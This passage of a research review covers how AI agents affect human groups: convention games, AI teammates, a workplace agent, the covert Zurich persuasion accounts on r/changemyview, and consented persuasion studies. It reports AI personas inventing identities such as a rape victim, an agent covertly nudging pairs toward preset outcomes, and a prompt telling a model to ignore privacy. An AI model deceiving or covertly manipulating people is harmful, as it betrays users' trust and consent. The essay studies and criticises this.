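With x_0 = 0, a = 1 and p = 0.125, the people have moved 1 − 0.875^10, or about 74 per cent, of the way toward the agents' position after ten rounds, and more than 99 per cent after forty. The agents' share of the group affects only how long this takes. Even one agent among a thousand people would eventually win all of them over, because it is the only member that never moves.

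Chen and colleagues' group with three agents did not follow this pattern and kept its term "rabbit". The obvious explanation is that the agents adapted too. If both sides adapt equally readily, they meet at p·a + (1 − p)·x_0. For three agents in a group of 24, this is 12.5 per cent of the way from the people's starting point to the agents'. If people adapt twice as readily as agents, the meeting point is at 22 per cent. With the same three agents, people might move nearly all the way or hardly at all, depending on how readily the agents adapt.

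Neither version of the model can produce a breakdown, because the distance between the two sides shrinks in every round. Agreement can fail only if people ignore or reject some of what they read.

### Resistance or misunderstanding

Chen and colleagues found signs of rejection in a questionnaire. After the game, each person reread nine of their own exchanges, guessed whether the partner had been an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's sentence. Ratings were about 0.46 points lower when people thought the partner was an AI, after adjusting for factors such as the sentence's length and its similarity to their own. The preference reversed in the group with eighteen agents, but that result comes from six people.

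These are opinions people gave after the game, not choices they made during it. They also had to guess from the sentences who was an AI. Someone who finds "an asymmetrical arrangement of triangles" unhelpful may both rate it low and attribute it to an AI for that reason, so the lower ratings could reflect a dislike of geometric descriptions.

A different tangram game suggests that at least part of the problem is misunderstanding. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), partners took turns describing one of ten figures so that the other could pick it out. Over 50 rounds, pairs of people improved from 81 to 93 per cent correct, while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. Pairs of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 improved from 56 to 99 per cent but still used 56 words per description. When a person was paired with GPT-5, accuracy rose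 from 54 per cent to only about 70. People playing with each other had mostly used comparisons such as "the ice skater", whereas the agents described the figures' geometry.

Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to write short comparisons, as people do. This time 59 per cent of participants took it for a human, so most had no reason to resist it as an AI. The mixed pairs did better than before, but they were still less accurate than pairs of people and reused fewer of each other's words. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners must see the figures in a similar way before they can build on each other's descriptions. A group with eight agents would contain many pairs without this similarity, whether or not anyone objects to AI.

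An AI label may also matter less when members can't tell who did what. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a game in which each small group saw only its combined result. The group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but labelling one member as an AI did not, although the researchers had expected the label to reduce cooperation.

### How large a determined minority has to be

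Researchers studied members who refuse to adapt long before they put language models in groups. A committed minority keeps promoting one option whatever the others do, and the critical mass is the share of the group it must make up to overturn an established convention. The averaging model has no such threshold, because one stubborn member is enough. But people who have to agree on a name can't move part of the way from "Mary" to "Susan", and as long as most partners say "Mary", they are more likely to match by saying it too.

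Theorists first put the critical mass low. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review by the physicist Andrea Baronchelli, puts it at about 10 per cent, based on simulations in which members choose at random among the names they have heard. Baronchelli then worked with Centola, Becker and others to test the idea on 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30 (*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, 2018). Random pairs had to name the person in a photograph, gaining 10 cents if they chose the same name and losing 10 cents if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, people working for the researchers began entering a different one and continued until the end.

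When these confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the group, an average of 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. When they made up 25 to 27 per cent, 72 to 100 per cent of the others were using it. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues explain the sudden change by assuming that people use whichever name they have heard most often in their last dozen or so encounters. Suppose 15 per cent of the group is committed to the new name and everyone else still uses the old one. A person then has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of hearing the new name in at least seven of twelve encounters. At 25 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches makes the next switch more likely, so a modest increase in the minority can set off a cascade.

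Chen and colleagues' stubborn agents made up a third of their group, a larger share than Centola and colleagues needed to overturn a convention, yet the group ended up with weak agreement instead of a new convention. Two differences between the experiments probably explain this. Centola and colleagues' confederates all typed the same word, which anyone could copy exactly, while the stubborn agents wrote whole sentences that varied from one agent to the next. The confederates also began only after the group had a convention to overturn, whereas the stubborn agents held on to their sentences from the first round, when the people had not yet agreed on anything.

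Groups made up entirely of language models have no single threshold either. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of agents, usually 24, played a similar game with letters as names. The committed share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 per cent, apparently one agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group was already using. With one model, no committed agents were needed because the group abandoned the weaker letter by itself.

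The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024, but newer results are just as uneven. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents running on two of the models abandoned the convention when 20 per cent of them were committed to an alternative. Agents on five other models did so only at 30 per cent or more, and those on another two kept the convention at every share tested.

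Ashery and colleagues also found that groups of agents favoured particular letters even when a single agent with no memory showed no preference. The preference came from how the model responded to its first few successes and failures, and it built up across the group because all the agents used the same model. Something similar may have happened with the tangram, where nobody told the agents to talk about triangles. An operator who tests one agent and finds it neutral can't be sure that twenty copies will be neutral together. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, also reports a follow-up in which groups running on the same model and doing the same task reached opposite outcomes only because one group was larger. Thresholds from groups of 24 may therefore not hold in a Discord server with thousands of members.

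### From a tangram to a political opinion

The participants arrived with no view on whether a tangram looked like a rabbit and no stake in the answer, and they earned money for matching each other. Chen and colleagues describe people's preference for sentences close to the group's average as conformity pressure, but participants could equally have preferred those sentences because they understood the rules.

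People evidently don't follow the agents around them when a game rewards avoiding the crowd instead of joining it. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which people and agents, in groups of 20, chose between two roads every day. Each road became slower as more of them took it. The agents, which ran on a small GPT-5.4 model, crowded onto one road because a message had warned that others would switch to the emptier one. People increasingly took the road the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80. Ezaki and colleagues ran eight groups for each mix of people and agents, so their result is much less likely than Chen and colleagues' to depend on one unusual group.

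Political and moral beliefs differ from both games because people hold them before they join the group and usually get nothing for giving them up. Lee and Lee's participants also moved less on questions of value. In simulations in their supplementary materials, Centola and colleagues made everyone prefer the old convention twice as much as the new one, and a committed minority could still overturn it. When people preferred the new one twice as much, a committed minority of less than 10 per cent was enough. But an established opinion may be stronger than a two-to-one preference, and some people would keep theirs even if everyone they met disagreed.

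Partisan divisions can also make it harder for a committed minority to change a consensus. Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, found this in a simulated society where some members communicate more than others. But when the committed members were the ones who communicated most, they needed only about a tenth as many people as when they were chosen at random. This is worrying for group chats because a persistent agent can reply to everybody at any hour, whereas everyone in the naming games had about the same number of turns. Three agents among 24 members might write half the messages, so capping the number of agents could leave much of their influence in place.

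Chen and colleagues' questionnaire also suggests that people can adopt a group's terms without liking them. Participants in the group with eighteen agents agreed less with the final description than those in the group with three, although they had been using it. This looks like compliance, but the group with eighteen agents included only six people. People also have few private beliefs about how to describe a tangram, so there is little for an agent to change.

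The experiment resembles ordinary politics most closely in the choice of words. Members of a community need common names for the things they argue about, and they benefit from using names that others understand. In the chat of Marta's apartment building, the tenants could write about a "rent increase" or a "rent adjustment". If several agents on the same model happened to use "adjustment" more often, some tenants would probably start to use it too, while still thinking that the rent was too high. The tangram game can't show whether their beliefs about the rent would later change.

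## One AI teammate in a small human team

The people in the tangram groups met only through the game, so they had no relationships for the agents to affect. Members of a real team depend on each other, and an agent could change how they treat one another even if it changed nobody's opinion. Several research groups have added a single agent to a small team and looked for such changes.

### Eighteen minutes about a stranded climber

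In July 2026, Nia Nixon and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Irvine, published *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*. In the study, 80 undergraduates split into small text chats and discussed for eighteen minutes whether to send a rescue team after a climber stranded near a summit as a storm approached. Midway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings and had not registered a route.

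Seventeen of the groups had three students. In the other sixteen, two students worked with an agent called Clever Lamarr, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. It was instructed to act as a peer and avoid the tone of a customer-service chatbot. *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) reports that the chat platform used random nicknames and that the agent's messages were limited to 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words.

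Nixon and colleagues scored the chats with Group Communication Analysis, in which software compares the content of each message with earlier ones. A student's responsivity is high if their messages relate closely to what others have written, and their social impact is high if others' later messages relate closely to theirs. The method also estimates how much new information a member contributes and how much meaning each message carries. A questionnaire measured belonging (feeling valued, accepted and connected) and status (feeling that members had an equal say and equal influence).

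The agent talked more than anyone else in all sixteen groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. The students in those groups also scored lower than students in all-human groups:

| Average per student | With an AI teammate | All-human group |
|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Social impact | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

The gaps in responsivity and social impact are both about a third and statistically significant. Status is also significantly lower. The gap in belonging is right at the threshold for significance once the researchers correct for the number of tests. These results come from SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), an online account that gives the averages without standard deviations or confidence intervals, so the effects are hard to compare with those in other experiments.

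Students also felt less valued in groups where the agent took up more of the conversation (r = -0.52). If each of the sixteen groups counts once, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about -0.03 to -0.81, so the true relationship could be anywhere from almost absent to very strong. The cause could also run the other way, since two students who don't get on may write little and leave more of the conversation to the agent.

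Nixon and colleagues checked whether the gap between the two kinds of group widened or narrowed around the news about the climber. They found no sign of either and concluded that the disadvantage appears immediately. But 33 groups are too few to rule out a gradual change.

### An AI or just a talkative teammate

The groups with an agent had one fewer human, which could by itself change how students respond to each other. But each student in these groups also wrote less, and one might expect students to write more when there are fewer people in the chat. Group size is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation.

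A harder problem is that no group had a human member who talked as much as Clever Lamarr and added as little, and such a person might have done the same damage. The responsivity score could also fall simply because, when one member writes much of the chat, the others have fewer of each other's messages to respond to. One experiment with a talkative human confederate and another with a quieter agent would help separate these causes.

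It is also unclear whether the students knew that Clever Lamarr was an AI. Neither Graffius nor SmarterArticles mentions an announcement, and the nicknames and the instructions to act as a peer would have made the agent harder to spot. The students may have felt left out by a colleague who kept talking, if they took it for a person, or resented sharing the chat with software, if they knew. The study therefore can't be counted as evidence specifically about disclosed or undisclosed AI teammates. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) suggests that secrecy would not have prevented an effect, because AI personas that participants failed to detect still affected psychological safety (the sense that one can speak up without being punished) and the quality of discussion.

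Other experiments make it more plausible that an AI can affect relations between people. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to an AI changed how the humans dealt with each other, including their social cohesion and shared vocabulary.

### Five weeks with Alex Ivy

The Irvine group's next study, *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), followed 17 student teams that chatted for about ten minutes a week with an agent called Alex Ivy. The software limited the agent to roughly 30 per cent of the turns. Operators can therefore partly control how much an agent talks, so Clever Lamarr's share of the conversation may not be typical.

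A separate program watched each chat and decided when Alex Ivy should write. In nine teams, the agent questioned quick agreement and raised perspectives nobody had considered. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to speak up and pointed out overlooked contributions, but it was not allowed to propose solutions or judge ideas. Students rated the AI's helpfulness after each session, so in this study they knew it was an AI.

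The students found the supportive agent less helpful in every session. But the teams that worked with it scored lower than the other teams at first and higher later on a short questionnaire about whether members combined ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. An agent that draws people out may therefore help in ways they don't give it credit for.

The evidence for this crossover is fairly weak. The questionnaire's three items were not very consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.64, and 0.7 is a common minimum), and the main analysis used only four sessions. The low starting point also comes from the first session, after which the researchers revised both versions of the agent. Nixon and colleagues argue that the revision can't have biased the comparison because both versions changed in the same way, but it might have helped the supportive agent more.

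The study also had no all-human teams, so it can't show whether the social drawbacks of having an AI teammate fade over five weeks. Alex Ivy returned every week but kept no memory of individual students.

### A colleague that writes unasked

Google has tried an agent that did have a memory. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes Team Agent, which more than twenty teams at a large technology company used over five months. Everyone who wrote the paper works at Google, and some of them developed the agent, but the researchers who did the interviews did not help build it. Team Agent wrote more than 11,000 of some 41,000 messages, or about a quarter.

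Each team had its own copy of the agent, with its own memory. An administrator chose which folders, documents and bug lists it could read by default. The software kept private conversations out of the context the agent used in the group. But if a team added the same copy to several channels, those channels shared a memory, and members worried that remarks from a chat with 20 people would appear in one with 1,500. The memory was also hard to inspect. One participant pointed out that when the agent agreed to respond less, nobody could tell where it had stored the instruction.

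Team Agent answered when tagged and also acted on what it read in the chat. It filed bugs, scheduled meetings, created documents and suggested that people continue a discussion elsewhere. It could start private conversations only with people on a list the team controlled. One participant still complained that, as far as they could remember, nobody on the team had agreed to such messages.

Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, choosing both supporters and critics. They did not count how many interventions people accepted, but the interviews give a good idea of which ones people welcomed. People liked it when the agent suggested a meeting after a long back-and-forth, or asked two people who were monopolising the 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread. One participant appreciated a private message about work that had drifted from the team's plan. The agent also found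 a bug using a method that a colleague thought no human would have tried.

The agent's interventions often failed when they depended on knowing what people meant or wanted. It posted a link to a poster before the poster's owner was ready to show it, and tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. It mistook lively debates for conflicts and offered to set up meetings, which somebody then had to turn down. Qadri and colleagues explain that the agent could detect how many messages people were sending but not what the exchange meant to them.

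People may also disagree about when an agent should speak. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), 89 people in chats of two to four reread their own conversations and marked where an added message would have helped, or indicated that none should appear. Some then saw the others' choices and reconsidered, but they kept their preferred moment in 85 per cent of these cases. Some may have kept it because the others agreed with them, but people do seem to have firm preferences about timing.

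Team Agent's users disagreed most about its private messages on tone. When an engineering lead told it in front of the team to stop talking, the agent sent the lead a private message asking for such feedback to stay private. The lead was impressed and showed the message to the team. In another team, the agent's objection to the language of a sarcastic joke "freaked" one member out. A third participant felt they had to be positive all the time to avoid the agent's complaints.

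Some of these reactions changed how colleagues dealt with each other. One participant described a bystander effect: when the agent responded to a request for help, people assumed someone was handling it, so nobody helped. Another suspected that the team was using its chat less. Some people set up chats without the agent, to discuss sensitive matters such as hiring or to have a place of their own. If those chats include only some members, the agent may have split the group even if it didn't persuade anyone.

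The study relies on memories from interviews and had no comparison teams without the agent, so it can show how the problems arise but not how common they were. The developers had given the agent a friendly persona and the job of coaching people on communication, so the operator was responsible for its habit of commenting on tone, although nobody had told it to object to that particular joke.

Other studies suggest subtler effects on relations between colleagues. In *Supporting Allyship in Virtual Collaboration with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a participant thought help might feel less genuine to someone who later learned that an AI had prompted it. *CHOIR* (2025) describes a chatbot that four university research labs used for a month to store and find shared knowledge. The chatbot answered 42 per cent of questions from existing documents. But some students asked it questions privately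 because they feared being judged, and this left lab directors less aware of what people did not know.

### Inviting the agent in and sending it away

Letting members decide when an agent takes part should help if its constant presence causes trouble. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three arrangements with 18 pairs of people who already knew each other. Each pair held three video discussions of about 12 to 15 minutes with Lisa, a voice agent running on GPT-4o. The researchers told participants that Lisa was an AI, but not that they had given it a preferred outcome for each discussion and told it to nudge people that way.

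In the roundtable arrangement, Lisa sat at a virtual table with the pair and could speak during pauses. In the peripheral arrangement, it waited at the edge of the screen and could raise a hand, but it could speak only after someone clicked to invite it in. Either person could also send it back out. In the breakout arrangement, Lisa was not in the shared call, and each person could talk to it alone in a private room.

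People used the invite button freely, often early on because they were curious about the raised hand. Most pairs then kept Lisa in for the rest of the discussion, even when it visibly annoyed them. Removing it could also mean negotiating with the other person. One participant gave in, saying "I don't want her in [but] you can invite her".

Pairs challenged Lisa's claims together, although some participants were gentler than they would have been alone because their partner was watching. When Lisa sided with one participant, that person worried that the other would feel outnumbered and deliberately supported the other's ideas.

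People had the most control in the private rooms, which probably helped cooperation the least. One person asked Lisa how to convince their partner, while the partner asked it for an argument to "destroy" the first person's reasoning. People brought back the points that suited them and sometimes claimed with little basis that Lisa agreed with them. They also tended to miss its nudges, because it praised their ideas before adding its own. This setup resembles a group with no agent, where a member brings in a private chatbot's words.

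Participants' ratings of Lisa's influence on the final decision did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. With 18 pairs, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and people can't report influence they didn't notice. The arrangements differed in Lisa's visibility and in the pair's control over it, so Johnson and colleagues can't tell which of the two mattered. Still, participants most often picked the peripheral arrangement as their first choice, and those with strong preferences reported looking out for Lisa's errors more there than in the private rooms.

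### When an AI helps a group talk

The best evidence of benefit comes from agents with a narrower role. In 2025, Mohammed Alsobay and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on facilitation in which 281 groups of five chose a city for a sporting event. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best city only by pooling it. Groups are known to do badly at this kind of task, called a hidden-profile task, because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

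Each group had no facilitator, a single message reminding members to share information, a human facilitator, or a facilitator running on GPT-4o. The AI facilitator got groups to share more information, mainly because the least active members participated more. It did little to worsen how people felt about the task or their group. But neither kind of facilitator significantly improved the final choice, apparently because even these groups didn't share enough information.

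This experiment gives stronger evidence about ties between members than the mountain rescue experiment does. It was far larger, and every group had five human members to discuss the choice, so differences in the number of people talking can't explain the result. It shows that an AI can take part in a group's conversation without noticeably harming the group, at least for one short task among people with no shared history.

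The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, presented in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The software counts the predicted rankings as votes and selects the winners. The members criticise the leading statement, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

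In experiments with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Outside judges also rated the machine's statements as clearer and less biased. Groups were less divided after the process, and the revised statements took account of minority criticism instead of just repeating the majority's view. The result also held in an online citizens' assembly that was demographically representative of the country.

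This is a real achievement, since people disagreed on the questions. But the human mediators were not professionals, and 56 per cent is a modest lead. Members also communicated only through the system and could find common ground without having to answer each other, so the experiments can't show how using such a mediator every day would affect relationships in a group chat.

People can benefit from AI at work without putting an agent in the chat. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) found in *The Cybernetic Teammate* that professionals at Procter & Gamble who used AI came up with more balanced solutions and reported more positive emotions. In the published version, which covers 791 professionals, individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. This is good for productivity, but an employer might conclude that people need fewer colleagues.

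### Summarising views and adding one

A mediator works with what members have written, while a peer adds its own opinions. If an agent in Marta's building writes that four tenants want to negotiate and two want to withhold rent, anyone can check this against the chat. If it writes that withholding rent would be reckless, the tenants have another opinion to weigh, and they can't tell whether it came from the model or from Marta's instructions.

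In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), students said that an AI mediator that represented no side could make conceding feel less like giving in to a teammate. That could help a stuck team, but it also gives a biased mediator an advantage over an openly partisan peer, because people have less reason to be on guard against it.

A summary can also steer a group by leaving out an awkward objection, putting one proposal first or describing a narrow majority as a consensus. The Habermas Machine lets members criticise a draft before it becomes the group's statement, so they can catch such mistakes. A bot that posts its summary straight into a busy chat protects them much less, because people who missed the discussion will probably read only the summary.

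Many agents do both jobs. Lisa often repeated a person's idea approvingly and then steered the idea towards the outcome Lisa preferred. In one pair, a plan for a Japanese tea ceremony turned into a discussion of trade routes after both people had talked to Lisa alone, and both seemed happy with the change.

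## Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit's r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, and passed them off as ordinary members. Unlike the volunteers in the experiments with AI colleagues and teammates, the forum's users did not know that they were taking part in a study.

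On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Anyone who replies directly to a post has to challenge some part of it. If a reply changes the poster's view, even slightly, the poster publicly acknowledges this by awarding it a delta (∆). *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft, gives the example of someone who wants higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects and awards a delta to a commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored.

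### How the accounts produced a comment

According to the draft, a short anonymous summary, a language model first excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o further trained on comments that had won deltas.

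For each post, the software generated sixteen candidate replies, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful or unethical content. The account then posted the chosen reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt for the model that guessed users' attributes. In it, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, and added "do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns".

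Press reports at the time counted more than 1,700 comments. Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive, which Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed in *How Far Did They Go?*. The archive contains 1,532 comments by 33 accounts (the paper's introduction gives 34) in 1,515 discussions. If it is complete, the accounts hardly ever commented more than once in a discussion. The draft also doesn't describe any memory of an account's earlier comments, so these were probably not persistent agents, and an account's life story could have changed from one comment to the next.

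### Invented lives

The moderators told the forum about the experiment in a post available as the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). They said the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label every comment and found a first-person claim to some identity or experience in 43 per cent of them. Many of these claims were probably much milder than the moderators' examples, since the label also covers remarks such as "I work in tech". Only 4 per cent of comments appealed to formal credentials, while 75 per cent cited outside sources such as laws or research.

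Jaidka and Ahmed also argue that the accounts were more adversarial than human commenters, because 93 per cent of the comments contained some disagreement. But the forum requires that direct replies to a post disagree with it, and the human figures come from earlier studies rather than the same discussions.

The language models wrote the false biographies, but the researchers are responsible for them because, by their own account, they read every comment. The draft mentions checking the comments for harm but not for truth, and it doesn't mention the invented identities.

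### What the deltas can show

The researchers left out posts that had since disappeared from the forum, which reduced their sample from 1,061 posts to 478. They report these results:

| Comments by | Share that earned a delta | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

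Random assignment covered only the three AI conditions, so only comparisons among them are experimental. Personalising comments by profiling the posts' authors made little visible difference. If each condition had about 160 posts, the true effect of personalisation could be anywhere from about 7 percentage points worse to 9 points better. The extra training on successful comments seems to have made the AI's comments less persuasive.

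The comparison with ordinary users is much weaker, because the study didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters. The human figure covers all direct replies, including one-line remarks and comments that arrived after the author had lost interest. A popular post may attract dozens of replies and yield one or two deltas, which lowers the human average. The AI accounts posted one polished reply, chosen from sixteen, while the discussion was still new.

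The researchers address some of this, reporting that the result held after they accounted for the timing of comments. They also compared the accounts with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year, and the generic AI did better than about 98 per cent of them. Among users who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year, the figure was about 96 per cent. Careless commenters can't explain these rankings, although regular users, unlike the AI accounts, could choose which posts to answer.

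The missing posts are another possible source of bias. Authors who delete a post may be less likely to have awarded a delta, and it is unclear from the draft whether the human figure also leaves out such posts. But even if none of the 583 missing posts had produced a delta for the AI, its overall rate would be about 6.6 per cent, still more than twice the human rate, so the accounts probably did earn deltas unusually often.

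It is less clear what the AI accounts earned their deltas for. The posters had asked strangers to argue with them, on a forum that rewards people for saying they were wrong. People who haven't asked for an argument may be much harder to persuade. A delta is also a public statement, so it could reflect compliance, and the researchers had no private or later answers to show whether the posters had really changed their minds.

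Many original posters also thought they were hearing from somebody with personal experience of the issue. The experiment had no condition in which comments were labeled as AI-written, and none that excluded invented biographies. A human commenter willing to lie about having survived rape might also collect more deltas than an honest one. The rates therefore reflect both argument and deception, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

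No journal published the study. The archive doesn't show which model or condition produced each comment, as Jaidka and Ahmed point out, so outsiders can't use it to check the rates in the table.

The researchers also write that users never raised the concern that AI had written the comments, and conclude that AI botnets could blend into online communities. Reddit's systems seem to have detected the accounts better than its users did. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. This fits the moderators' list, in which only 13 of the 33 or 34 accounts were still active. A researcher was behind the remaining accounts, so human verification (a check that a person controls an account) might not have stopped them.

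### Deception and consent

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished the study. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised, but wrote that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify disobeying the rules. They called the setting ethical because people on the forum ask for arguments against their views. A magazine report in the AI Incident Database quotes a later Reddit comment in which they said that none of the AI-generated comments advocated harmful positions.

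The first point has some merit. Most persuasion experiments use paid volunteers who know they are being watched, and the draft gives this as the reason for running a field experiment. Labeling each comment would have changed what the study measured.

The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, because their users had come to discuss their views with people and had not agreed to be profiled or experimented on. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. This design is safer but only a partial substitute, because someone who wrote an old post can't reply to the AI.

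They also objected that such an experiment harms the community as well as the individuals in it. Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, made the same point in a post quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025): "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?" If they don't, they may doubt a real survivor who tells her story on the forum.

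The researchers' defence doesn't really address the damage a comment can do when readers find out who wrote it, even if its content is harmless. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says that low risk doesn't remove the need for consent. She describes taking part in research as providing a service, so people have to know about even small risks. The moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first.

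The researchers and moderators also disagreed about what the university had approved. The researchers cited an approval number. The moderators said the ethics committee had authorised "values based arguments" and the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. According to the university, the committee reviewed a project in April 2024 on using AI to reduce polarisation, and one of its four studies involved chatbots in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not comply with the rules.

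### The response

The moderators filed a complaint with the university and waited for its answer before telling the forum on 26 April. The ethics commission had issued the principal investigator a formal warning but said it had no legal power to stop publication. The university also argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, because the insights were important and the risks minimal.

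That position soon changed. Two days after the announcement, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned all the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the research team. The university then told 404 Media that the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish, and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult the affected communities beforehand. According to Research Live, the researchers offered the forum a "full and deeply felt apology" and permanently stopped using the data.

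### Persuasion experiments with consent

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions have since tested AI persuasion on people who gave informed consent. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June 2026 before peer review, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. Participants didn't learn whether their partner was a person or an AI. This weakens the Zurich researchers' case because it shows that a study can conceal the partner's identity from people who know they are in an experiment, although such a study can't reproduce ordinary conditions on Reddit.

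In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned them to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a neutral chat about something else, which fixes the main weakness of the Zurich comparison. Relative to the neutral chat, ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and the AI by an average of 13.9 over the first two experiments. Debaters who returned after about eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, shifted opinions by 9.7 points.

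The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This restricted version is probably the better guide to group chats, where 300-word messages would soon annoy people. It was still as persuasive as a major international competition's finalist or semi-finalist who had researched the issues for some sixteen hours.

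Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, or with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. But the sum was small, participants had only just received the money from the researchers, and they decided right after the conversation.

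In September 2026, the team contacted everyone again. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated their opinions, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an amount indistinguishable from zero (0.4). When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

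The 1.9 points are some of the best evidence of conversion so far, although the researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, so it deserves some caution. But most of the effect disappeared. If opinions on r/changemyview behave in the same way, many of the deltas were awarded for changes of mind that later faded.

### From one reader to a community

The Zurich team's accounts argued against whatever each poster believed, so one account might defend a policy that another attacked. Even if every comment had changed the poster's mind, the forum would not have moved towards any particular position. Coordinated personas that all promote the same cause, like those in some political campaigns on Telegram and X, could move a group in one direction.

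The reported rates also imply only about 70 deltas in the 478 discussions the researchers analysed. The draft doesn't measure what other readers came to believe. The accounts collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, but people can like a comment without changing their minds. Post authors still decided which comments deserved a delta, and the moderators set the rules and could lock every comment by the remaining accounts.

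The conversations in the later experiments were private and between strangers, with no other members to disagree with the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues add that people outside a paid study may not give an AI 14 minutes of their attention, and that the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. An agent that belongs to a group chat can reach people more easily and can try to persuade them again the next day. The experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

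## Chatbot personas whose users found communities for them

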